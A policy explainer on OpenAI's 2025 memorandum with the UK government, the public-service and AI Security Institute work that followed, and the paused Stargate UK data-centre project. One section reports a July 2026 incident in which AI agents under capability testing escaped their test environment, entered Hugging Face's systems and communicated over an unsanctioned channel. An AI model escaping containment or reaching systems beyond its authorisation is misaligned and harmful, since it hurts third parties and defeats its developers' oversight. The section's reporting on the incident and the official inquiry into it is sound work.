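# OpenAI and the United Kingdom: the July 2025 memorandum and Stargate UK

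## What the July 2025 memorandum says and why the government signed it

On 21 July 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, and Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intent about AI in public services, data centres and safety research. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has four sections and fewer than 600 words, and it commits its signatories to rather less than the government's press release suggested. Two months later OpenAI and its partners announced a larger arrangement, Stargate UK, to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain. OpenAI paused it in April 2026.

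### The parties and their plans

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the language models behind it. When it announced the agreement, OpenAI (2025) said Britain was one of its top three markets for both paid subscribers and developers who build products on its models. The company had opened its first international office in London in 2023, and by the time of the announcement it employed more than 100 people in the UK.

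OpenAI signed the memorandum with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak's government created the department in 2023, partly to "drive forward a modern digital government", according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026 the new prime minister divided up its functions, and the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the testing of advanced models, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

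The memorandum refers twice to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Kyle had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford and published that January. Clifford made 50 recommendations under three goals: laying foundations such as computing power, data and skills; spreading the use of AI across the public and private sectors; and building British companies at the frontier of the technology. He called the plan an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using today's systems. If it continued, a country with no stake in advanced AI might have decisions about its science and work "made entirely outside our borders".

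Two ideas in the plan, neither of which requires a contract or money, read like instructions for the July memorandum. Clifford wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", and he recommended "two-way partnerships with AI vendors and startups" (recommendation 33), in which officials would learn what products were coming and tell the vendors what government needed.

Clifford also sorted computing power by who controls it. The public sector owns or allocates "sovereign" compute, which would be the smallest share. "Domestic" compute sits in Britain, but private companies own and run it. The rest is "international" and comes through agreements with allies. By these definitions, a privately owned British data centre serving OpenAI's models would be domestic rather than sovereign, although the memorandum uses the word "sovereign" three times.

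Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones to attract private builders. In these areas, the government eases planning and access to power for AI data centres. Ministers accepted the idea in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) and chose Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first site, starting at 100 megawatts with plans to reach 500. The zones had drawn more than 200 bids when Kyle and Altman signed, but the government had given few details of the benefits. It set them out in November, in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025): priority for grid capacity that other projects give up, a national team of planning experts, and from April 2027 an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, with smaller discounts in Cumbria and the North East. The government estimated that a 500-megawatt data centre would save up to £80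 million a year. It had designated five zones by January 2026, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026).

The AI Security Institute is the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce, was launched at the Bletchley Park AI summit in 2023, and was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but its work also depends on access to companies' models before release. In July 2025 no British statute obliged developers to grant that access. OpenAI and others gave it voluntarily, so ministers who wanted the testing to continue had an ongoing reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Clifford had advised that any future regulation should make it a top priority to preserve the "trust and collaboration" the institute had built up.

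OpenAI had a general offer for governments, set out in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025). It included help with data centres on their own soil, a ChatGPT customised for their citizens, continued work on security controls, and a start-up fund with money from both sides. Partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate all this with the US government. RTÉ reported that eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each with a differently structured deal. The British memorandum does not mention the programme and matches only some of the offer, chiefly the data centres and the security work. It does not include a national ChatGPT, a start-up fund or British money for Stargate.

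### Four sections, three undertakings

The memorandum's opening section sets out shared aims but contains no commitments. In it, DSIT and OpenAI say that AI could be the most transformative technology of the age, that they share a vision of a British AI industry "rooted in democratic values", and that their partnership will support the goal of building "sovereign AI". They describe that goal as ensuring that the UK "continues to drive critical AI research and participates actively" in developing the technology. This is much looser than Clifford's concept of sovereign compute, because a country could participate actively in AI without controlling any data centres.

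In the second section, on adoption, the two parties "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for using advanced models across government and business, to make civil servants more efficient and to help small businesses and citizens find their way around public services. This commits them only to looking for opportunities, and everything more specific is introduced with "may". The collaboration may include projects across departments in justice, defence and security, and education technology. The parties may also explore how to deploy AI in line with British safety standards, hold AI skills workshops, and try to gather the public's views and act on them. Justice and defence are among the most sensitive subjects in the document, and neither party has committed to any work on them.

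Under the infrastructure section, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the Action Plan's priorities. This work "may include exploring" OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones and other efforts to strengthen Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy new models. The parties "may also explore avenues" to AI-enabled research facilities. Because even this exploration is optional, OpenAI could comply with the section without any involvement in a Growth Zone.

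The fourth section, on technical information exchange, has the firmest wording. OpenAI and the UK government "will collaborate" to understand what the models can do and what security risks they pose, and to reduce those risks. This section names the government as a whole, whereas the earlier ones name DSIT. The means are again optional, and may include a new information-sharing programme with the AI Security Institute in addition to its existing partnership with OpenAI, wider knowledge of model capabilities across government, joint safety research, and safeguards for the public.

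In the UK government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, DSIT said that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with the institute. The memorandum lists a programme for doing so only as something the collaboration may include. OpenAI summarised the contents more accurately as "non-binding commitments to explore".

### What the closing sentences mean

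The memorandum describes itself as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Either side can drop it without penalty, and neither can sue the other over it. It leaves existing contracts unchanged, which mattered because Whitehall was already using OpenAI's models in some of its own tools. The clumsily worded final sentence says the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which most naturally means that signing neither earns OpenAI a sale nor rules one out. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* notes that the government could still accept a deal on Claude models if OpenAI's rival Anthropic offered one. The government has also signed AI memorandums with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere, according to *Government Departments: Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by DSIT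 minister Kanishka Narayan (2026).

Justice is one of the fields in the memorandum, but the memorandum brings the Ministry of Justice no closer to a licence for ChatGPT. If the ministry wanted its staff to use the product, it would have to buy it under the Procurement Act, which came into force on 24 February 2025, as Baroness Jones (2025), another DSIT minister, noted in a letter to a fellow peer. A sizeable purchase normally requires a competitive tender or another route that the Act allows, such as an order under a framework for which suppliers have already competed. The ministry would also need a contract with a price, a term and clauses on what OpenAI may do with the text that staff type in. Because court and prison files hold sensitive personal data, officials would very probably have to complete a data protection impact assessment, which UK law requires before any processing likely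 to put people's rights at high risk. The purchase could fail at any of these points. The ministry later needed a separate agreement for civil servants to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) that October.

### What each side hoped to gain

Kyle's case was partly economic and partly about influence. In the press release, DSIT listed possible investment in data centres and Growth Zones, a larger OpenAI office in London, more efficient public services and better knowledge of AI's risks. Kyle spoke of high-paid jobs and of giving the country "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward". OpenAI could plausibly deliver the jobs and the investment. The memorandum offers less support for the claim about agency, because it gives Britain no say over what OpenAI builds or when it releases it. At most, Britain might learn sooner what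 was coming. The large sums in the press release, £2 billion behind the Action Plan and up to £500 million for sovereign AI, were public money, and the memorandum does not commit OpenAI to spend anything.

Altman talked more about Britain's gains than OpenAI's, calling AI "a core technology for nation building" and saying it was time to deliver on the Action Plan. But OpenAI also had a clear interest in the deal. Britain was already one of its best markets, and Clifford had just urged the British state to become "a great customer" for AI. OpenAI had also said in May that it wanted countries to build on "democratic AI rails", meaning systems like its own, in partnership with Washington. Engadget's writer guessed that an early show of collaboration might also win OpenAI "a sweeter deal down the road".

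The memorandum must have looked like a good bargain to ministers, who spent nothing, remained free to buy elsewhere, and got a chance of investment and closer contact with one of the leading AI laboratories. But it gave them nothing they could enforce against OpenAI. It contains no sum of money, timetable or measure of success, and Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* noted the missing measures within days. In March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement* (2026), named none, but pointed to the published memorandums and gave examples of work in progress. Spending would also be hard to use as a measure, because DSIT does not collate what departments spend on AI, as Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords in December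 2025 in an answer on the site Parallel Parliament.

### The dispute over detail and public data

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail". Computing reported that Onwurah wanted to know what public data OpenAI would have for training its models, and wanted assurance that the data would stay in the UK and under UK data protection law. Onwurah cited as a warning the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office used evidence from faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches.

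Martha Dark, executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, argued that the government's store of public data "would be of enormous commercial value to OpenAI" in training the next ChatGPT, and that ministers were too ready to believe the sales pitches of big technology companies. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, thought it "just crazy" to sign a memorandum with an AI company at all.

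A DSIT spokesperson replied that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets", and that any later decision, including on procurement, would have to follow the usual processes. In September, Narayan (2025) repeated in another written answer, *OpenAI: Data Protection*, that the memorandum grants no access to public data, and added that it does not commit the government to any spending.

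Onwurah is plainly right about the lack of detail. Apart from general declarations, the memorandum contains three sentences in which anyone undertakes to do anything, and two of those are about identifying things. DSIT could fairly answer that details belong in contracts, and that a vague text which binds nobody is less dangerous than a vague contract. But Onwurah was asking for transparency about how the relationship would work, and the memorandum contains very little about that.

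Both sides have a point about data, because the word "data" does not appear in the memorandum. DSIT is right that nothing in the text gives OpenAI access to a dataset, and that a non-binding statement could not override data protection law. But Onwurah had asked for guarantees, and the text contains none. It does not rule out training on public data or require data to stay in the country. DSIT's denial is about this partnership and does not cover later agreements.

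The government's other papers give Dark's worry more support. Clifford had recommended that ministers identify at least five valuable public datasets to make available to AI researchers and innovators, taking account of privacy and the data's value. In their response, ministers added that a new sovereign AI unit would explore "making available high-potential data sets for partnered companies". Six months later, DSIT said in its press release about the memorandum that its sovereign AI money would be spent on backing national champions and "partnering with world leading companies like OpenAI". Together, these statements make OpenAI look like a candidate for such access, but neither paper confirms this, and the unit's main purpose was to support British champions. Government policy allowed for what Dark described, but nobody has shown that the government planned it. If ministers did offer OpenAI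 a dataset, protection would have to come from data protection law and whatever contract the two sides agreed.

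## What followed in public services and safety testing

Government engineers had already spent well over a year building tools on OpenAI's models when Kyle and Altman signed the memorandum. Very little of OpenAI's work with the British state since then can be shown to have come from the memorandum. Most of it either started earlier or falls under a separate agreement.

### Tools that came first

Humphrey is a set of AI tools for civil servants, built by DSIT's Incubator for AI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against training AI on copyrighted work without permission, used a freedom-of-information request to find out which companies' models it ran on. The Guardian published the answer in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025), five weeks before the memorandum. Three of the tools used OpenAI's GPT models: Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, and Lex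 and Parlex, which search legislation and parliamentary records. A fourth, Redbox, helped officials draft and summarise, and used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government had no overarching contract with any of these companies. It paid for what it used through existing cloud contracts, so its engineers could swap one company's model for another's.

Consult is the best documented of the four. A large consultation can bring in tens of thousands of written answers, which officials or hired consultants would otherwise read and tally by hand. According to DSIT's *Consult*, an official record from May 2025, the tool gives GPT-4o a series of separate tasks. The model first adds background about the policy to the consultation question. It then labels each response as for or against the proposal and picks out recurring themes from batches of responses. In a consultation on advertising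 unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice". The model then merges duplicate themes, rewords them neutrally, and matches each response to the themes it raises. Officials review the results and can change them. The model runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and DSIT states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the responses or train on them.

In an early evaluation, DSIT treated a senior policy adviser's choice of themes as correct. Consult matched it 62% of the time, and two human analysts matched it 70–73% of the time. The tool did better on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. It sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to DSIT's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. DSIT reported that Consult agreed with at least one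 of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because agreeing with either of two groups is easier than agreeing with one in particular. Consult also did better on a fairer measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

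The tool is still used on a small scale. By July 2026 the incubator had tried it on 26 live consultations and estimated that it had saved over £500,000, according to its web page *Building better government*. Manual analysis costs the government around £20 million a year. In September the incubator was not accepting new consultations and planned a wider rollout in 2027, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. It had already retired Redbox in 2025, once departments could get similar products such as Microsoft's Copilot.

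When it announced the memorandum, OpenAI also pointed to a chatbot that advised small businesses using information from GOV.UK, the government's website. The chatbot was GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service had been developing since 2023. The business pilot dates from November 2024, when the team described it in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The pilot used GPT-4o and was open to up to 15,000 business users, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*.

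OpenAI has since lost that work to Anthropic. By March 2026 the latest version of GOV.UK Chat ran on Anthropic's Claude models, according to the team's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The chatbot is now part of the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users when Civil Service World published *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) launched a different chatbot, on business.gov.uk, with OpenAI's GPT-5, which it had chosen from several companies' models, according to DBT's *AI Chatbot*. Officials were evidently choosing models product by product, and the memorandum gave OpenAI no visible advantage.

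### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

On 22 October 2025 OpenAI announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, was to present the deal at an OpenAI event in London the next day. OpenAI began its announcement by mentioning the memorandum and wrote of "building on this momentum", but it described the deal as a new agreement that followed a successful pilot.

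Franzi Hasford, a fellow in the Ministry of Justice's AI unit, helped to write the ministry's AI plan, which came out in July 2025 after months of talks with interested groups. In *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice*, Hasford (2025) recalled using ChatGPT Enterprise to draft, summarise and criticise the plan's many versions. Hasford found the first AI draft polished but too broad, with the hard choices left unresolved. Given how long the work took, the ministry was very probably using ChatGPT before Kyle and Altman signed the memorandum.

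The October agreement added an option for British business customers to store their data in the UK, which OpenAI offered from 24 October. The ministry was the first to benefit. In the press release *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, the government said it had secured the offer through OpenAI's partnership with the ministry, and promised "secure, sovereign servers". The option covers stored content such as conversations, files and images. Other information may still leave the country, including data about the customer's workspace and data in temporary processing, according to TechRadar's *UK ChatGPT users will finally have a say*. For the ministry, the arrangement partly meets Onwurah's July request, but it does not guarantee that all data stays in Britain.

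In its press release, the government also said that thousands of staff would use AI "to cut 240,000 days of burdensome admin". The figure was a forecast of the most time that all the ministry's AI tools together might save in a year. Those tools include Justice Transcribe, an in-house tool that records and summarises probation officers' meetings. The government gave no separate figure for ChatGPT.

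About a year later, ChatGPT was still a fairly small part of the Ministry of Justice's AI work. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress review with figures up to September 2026, described ChatGPT as a pilot for complex reasoning, research, coding and specialist technical work. Every member of staff had Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and more than 12,000 probation officers had Justice Transcribe. The ministry was still evaluating ChatGPT before deciding how widely to use it.

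### No trials under the memorandum

In early 2026 Valliance, an AI consultancy, sent DSIT a freedom-of-information request about the memorandum. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance asked how soon the public would benefit, what the government had chosen to work on first, and how many projects were past the experimental stage. DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026).

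Tarek Nseir, Valliance's co-founder, said that Britain had plenty of ambition and spending but was failing at delivery, and that public trust would erode if flagship partnerships produced nothing visible. Valliance earns its money from AI projects and so has an interest in seeing more of them, but the admission came from DSIT itself.

Ministers maintained that the work was active. On 18 March, days before the press reported DSIT's answer, Narayan told Parliament that the government was "already working with these firms to deliver on UK objectives". As an example, he cited OpenAI's collaboration with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation", which presumably meant the offer to store data in the UK.

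DSIT's freedom-of-information answer is compatible with Narayan's, because it covered only DSIT and only trials under the memorandum, while the Ministry of Justice had its own agreement. But if that agreement was separate, ministers can't fairly present it as a result of the memorandum. Even if they could, 2,500 licences for a commercial product would be modest compared with the "sovereign solutions to the UK's hardest problems" envisaged in the memorandum. OpenAI and DSIT had undertaken only to identify opportunities, which required little of them, so neither broke its word by holding no trials.

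The memorandum also raised the possibility of AI skills workshops. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a £1 million donation to the King's Trust, a youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills over 18 months. Those not in education, work or training will have priority. That is £40 a head if the scheme reaches its target, although the money supports a wider programme of qualifications. OpenAI will also contribute expertise, and the scheme will include work experience, according to *OpenAI commits £1 million to The King's Trust to build AI skills* (Lake, 2026). The donation is an arrangement between a company and a charity, separate from the memorandum. The OpenAI Academy, which offers free training, is also OpenAI's own programme.

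### Testing, research money and a biosecurity laboratory

The safety work has produced more results, but it also began before July 2025. The memorandum published by the UK government refers to an "existing partnership" between OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers look for dangerous abilities in OpenAI's models and ways around their safeguards, and OpenAI can fix what they find before release. In the same March 2026 answer, Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI and Anthropic had each dealt with dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

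This is the clearest practical benefit in the government's dealings with OpenAI, because the institute found weaknesses in time for them to be repaired. In the answer, Narayan did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were, so it is hard to judge how large the benefit was. Narayan also did not attribute any change in the testing to the memorandum, or mention the new information-sharing programme that the two sides had said they might set up.

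OpenAI has also contributed to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Lammy and Narayan announced the contribution in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as Republic World (2026) reported. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and with support from Microsoft and others the fund rose to over £27 million, according to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The pledge fits the memorandum's mention of safety research collaborations, but it was a separate commitment. The institute now tests OpenAI's models while running a research fund that OpenAI helps to pay for.

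The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026, involves a much larger sum. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation that uses AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will be research partners.

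Only the government is contributing cash. The companies are offering credits and access, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such credits normally buy only the donor's own services at the donor's own prices, so they probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. They could still be worth a great deal to scientists who need to run large models. The Cabinet Office did not present the laboratory as a product of the memorandum, which does not mention biology. The closest it comes is a line about possibly exploring AI-enabled research facilities.

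### The break-out of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and its engineers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. AI agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. This was the kind of event Britain would want to learn about through the information exchange.

Koopman (2026) reported in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* that by 22 July the AI Security Institute was investigating the breach and whether something similar could happen at other leading developers. A government spokesperson said the institute was studying how an AI system had come to pursue its goals "through unintended and unauthorised means". The spokesperson urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences and said the institute was still working with OpenAI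 and other laboratories.

In its statement, the government did not say when OpenAI had told British officials, or whether they had heard before the public did. This matters because early warning is one of the main benefits a government could hope for from a voluntary exchange of information. The institute responded quickly enough, but that does not show the exchange worked, since researchers could have begun the same study after reading OpenAI's public account.

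Even a good testing partnership might not have prevented the break-out. The institute's pre-release tests examine a model's abilities and safeguards, but the July break-out also depended on weaknesses the agents found in OpenAI's own infrastructure. The memorandum neither gives the institute a right to inspect how OpenAI isolates its experiments nor requires OpenAI to report accidents.

Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the matter with Narayan, by then a minister attending Cabinet, in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The government and OpenAI had agreed to work together on security risks more than a year earlier. Onwurah noted that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, which reporting requirements applied to such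 incidents, and whether Narayan thought them adequate.

Onwurah also asked what the government had discussed with developers about containing AI systems, and how confident it was that the developers tested their models rigorously enough before release. The last question about the incident was whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering new legal requirements. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September.

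## Stargate UK: the plan, the money and the pause

The memorandum committed OpenAI only to looking for ways to support Britain's data-centre plans. On 16 September 2025 OpenAI, the American chip maker NVIDIA and the British data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK, a more specific plan with a named site and a stated number of chips. When OpenAI paused the project seven months later, it had not leased the chips and nobody had started building at the site.

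### Who was to do what

Nscale would build and run the data centres, NVIDIA would supply the GPUs (the chips used to train and run large AI models), and OpenAI would be the customer. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Offtake here means buying computing capacity that another company builds and operates, and OpenAI had not yet agreed to buy any. The partners expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle in the new North East AI Growth Zone.

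OpenAI wanted the capacity for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance, research and national security. A bank or ministry that had to keep its data under British law could have used OpenAI's models without sending anything to servers abroad. The storage option that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 meets only part of this need. NVIDIA (2025) said it expected OpenAI to use the chips "to serve its models", which means running finished models for users. None of the partners mentioned training new models in Britain.

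The three companies differed in how certain they sounded. NVIDIA said the chips would be operating in Nscale's British data centres by 2026. Nscale (2025) presented Stargate UK as part of a "historic commitment" to install up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. That total included 31,000 for Stargate UK, 23,040 for Microsoft at a separate data centre in Loughton, Essex, and 4,600 for NVIDIA's own cloud service. Over half of it therefore depended on OpenAI taking 31,000 GPUs, the upper end of a range it had only offered to explore. If OpenAI had taken only the first 8,000, the total would have been 35,640.

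### The state visit and the Tech Prosperity Deal

The companies timed their announcement for President Trump's state visit, during which the British and American governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum of understanding. It covers cooperation on nuclear energy and quantum technology, joint AI research, common AI standards, and promoting exports of data centres and AI models. Like OpenAI's memorandum with DSIT, the deal sets out intentions and relies on goodwill.

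In December 2025 newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the talks on carrying out the deal. According to Kirkwood, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted but were still stuck on Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, a levy on the revenues of large technology companies. In August the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs over the tax was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). By late October Kirkwood judged that the deal had only partly revived.

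The dispute probably had little direct effect on Stargate UK. The companies had announced their investments alongside the deal rather than under it, so suspending the deal did not release anyone from an obligation. OpenAI did not mention the suspension when it explained the pause.

### What Stargate UK would have cost

OpenAI never disclosed a price for Stargate UK. Ministers and companies announced several large sums at about the same time, and these are easy to mistake for the project's price, as in TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*.

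| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £150bn | US investment of all kinds announced around the state visit |
| £31bn | Pledges by US technology companies, mostly for AI infrastructure |
| £30bn | The North East AI Growth Zone: £10bn from the investment firm Blackstone and £20bn described as potential |
| Up to £11bn | British data centres planned by NVIDIA and all its partners, with up to 120,000 GPUs |
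| £2bn | Nscale's data centre at Loughton |

Microsoft's pledge of $30bn (£22bn) would make up about 70% of the £31bn package. OpenAI was one of several other companies involved.

The £11bn is the best basis for a rough estimate, because NVIDIA counted Stargate UK among the projects that sum would support. Dividing it by 120,000 GPUs gives about £92,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre. At that rate, the first 8,000 would cost around £730 million and the full 31,000 around £2.8 billion. Nscale and its lenders would have had to provide most of this money upfront, while OpenAI would have paid for the capacity as it used it.

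### The electricity bill

Nscale planned 50 megawatts for 23,040 GPUs at Loughton, or a little over 2 kilowatts each. At that ratio, 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 megawatts and the full 31,000 would need about 67. Cobalt Park has about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, so the full plan would have needed nearly twice the park's existing capacity, or other sites as well.

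Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). To illustrate what this could mean for Stargate UK, we can assume a price of £200 per megawatt-hour in Britain and £50 in the United States, with the chips running at full load all year.

| | 8,000 GPUs | 31,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 152,000 MWh | 589,000 MWh |
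| Bill at £200 per MWh | £30 million | £118 million |
| Bill at £50 per MWh | £8 million | £29 million |
| Largest Growth Zone discount in the North East | £2 million | £8 million |

The Growth Zone discount is at most £14 per megawatt-hour in the North East. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that wind farms in Scotland and northern England often generate more electricity than the grid can carry south, so a data centre that uses the power nearby saves the system money. Ministers offered to pass on some of that saving. They calculated the £14 cap for a hypothetical 500-megawatt data centre, according to CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred*, but Stargate UK would have been far smaller.

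On these assumptions, the discount closes less than a tenth of the gap with America. Even if British power cost only £100 per megawatt-hour and American power £25, the discount would close less than a fifth of the gap.

But electricity is not the main cost of an AI data centre. If Nscale spread the £730 million for the first phase over five years, it would need to recover almost £150 million a year before interest and staff. The extra £23 million a year for British power would make the first phase roughly 15% more expensive than the same chips in America. That difference would matter to a company choosing between sites, but a customer with a strong reason to keep its data in Britain might well pay it.

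### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026, just after the end of the quarter in which it was supposed to explore taking the first chips. Verdict reported that it had not gone ahead with leasing them. OpenAI said it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The company gave no date. The government called the decision disappointing. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, quoted a DSIT spokesperson as saying the department was still working with OpenAI and others "to strengthen UK compute capacity".

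The energy explanation is credible but incomplete. The price gap is large, and the Growth Zone discount closes little of it. New data centres also wait three to eight years for a grid connection, according to The Next Web, compared with 18 to 24 months for construction. But British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025, so high prices better explain why Britain was an unattractive place to build than why OpenAI changed its mind that spring.

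Regulation is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's statement did not specify which rules it meant, but commentators took it to mean copyright. The government had at first favoured letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, publishers and others objected, and in late March 2026 ministers backed down to an interim position without such an exception. The exception matters to a company that wants to train models in Britain, but Stargate UK was for running them. The Next Web argued that owning or using infrastructure in Britain could still expose OpenAI to stricter British rules in future. That is possible, but OpenAI already had millions of British users and an office in London, so a law that covered models trained abroad might well affect it even without a new data centre.

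Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that citing regulation was "laughable", since other European countries had similar copyright disputes. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, believed the concerns about energy and copyright were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He also suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for more support. OpenAI named two things that ministers could change, which would suit that purpose, but there is no direct evidence of such a plan.

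OpenAI had a strong reason to limit its spending. It had just raised $122 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg Law reported the pause as part of an effort to rein in its spending plans. According to Kelly's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, OpenAI and the software company Oracle had reportedly dropped the expansion of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, a month earlier amid concerns about financing. British energy prices and copyright law cannot explain that decision. However, construction continued at OpenAI's other American sites, so the company was choosing between projects rather than stopping them all.

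The most likely explanation for the pause combines money and energy. OpenAI was looking for spending it could avoid, and Stargate UK was expensive to run. The project was also easy to drop, because OpenAI had promised only to explore a purchase and could leave without breaking a contract.

### What reporters found at the sites

By then journalists had begun checking whether anyone was building the promised data centres. In March 2026 Aisha Down of the Guardian visited the Loughton site, where Nscale had said its supercomputer would be running by the end of the year, and found a working scaffolding yard. Nscale had said that buying the site confirmed its investment in Britain, but land records at the time still listed another company as the owner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

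Cobalt Park was no further along. When OpenAI announced the pause, Computer Weekly found no planning applications for new data-centre capacity there and no construction. This is stronger evidence about the full plan than about its first phase, since Nscale could conceivably have put 8,000 GPUs into existing buildings. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement. That fits the other evidence of how little OpenAI had decided, although a customer renting capacity does not necessarily need to inspect the land, which would be Nscale's job.

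The Guardian's March investigation raised a more serious problem for the government. DSIT had issued a press release saying that Nscale had signed a contract to invest £1.9 billion. Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) reports that DSIT now acknowledged that no such contract existed, and said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The sum is about $2.5 billion, the amount Nscale had said it intended to invest in British data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. It looks very much as though officials had described the company's plan as a signed contract.

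DSIT rejected the Guardian's description of such pledges as "phantom investments", saying that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion in private investment since the government took office and was growing 23 times faster than the wider economy. These figures don't answer the criticism, because if DSIT does not check whether companies carry out their pledges, the public can learn little from the total "attracted" about how much they have spent.

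DSIT can reasonably defend not auditing the pledges in the ordinary sense, because the money belongs to the companies and they are entitled to change their plans. Patrick Sullivan of the Parliament Street think tank called for a public inquiry and spoke of "wasteful spending", but an unfulfilled private pledge does not in itself waste public money. The harm is that ministers, councils and grid planners may base decisions on data centres that nobody will build. DSIT could reduce that risk quite cheaply by publishing, for each pledge, whether the company has a site, planning permission, a grid connection and a signed customer.

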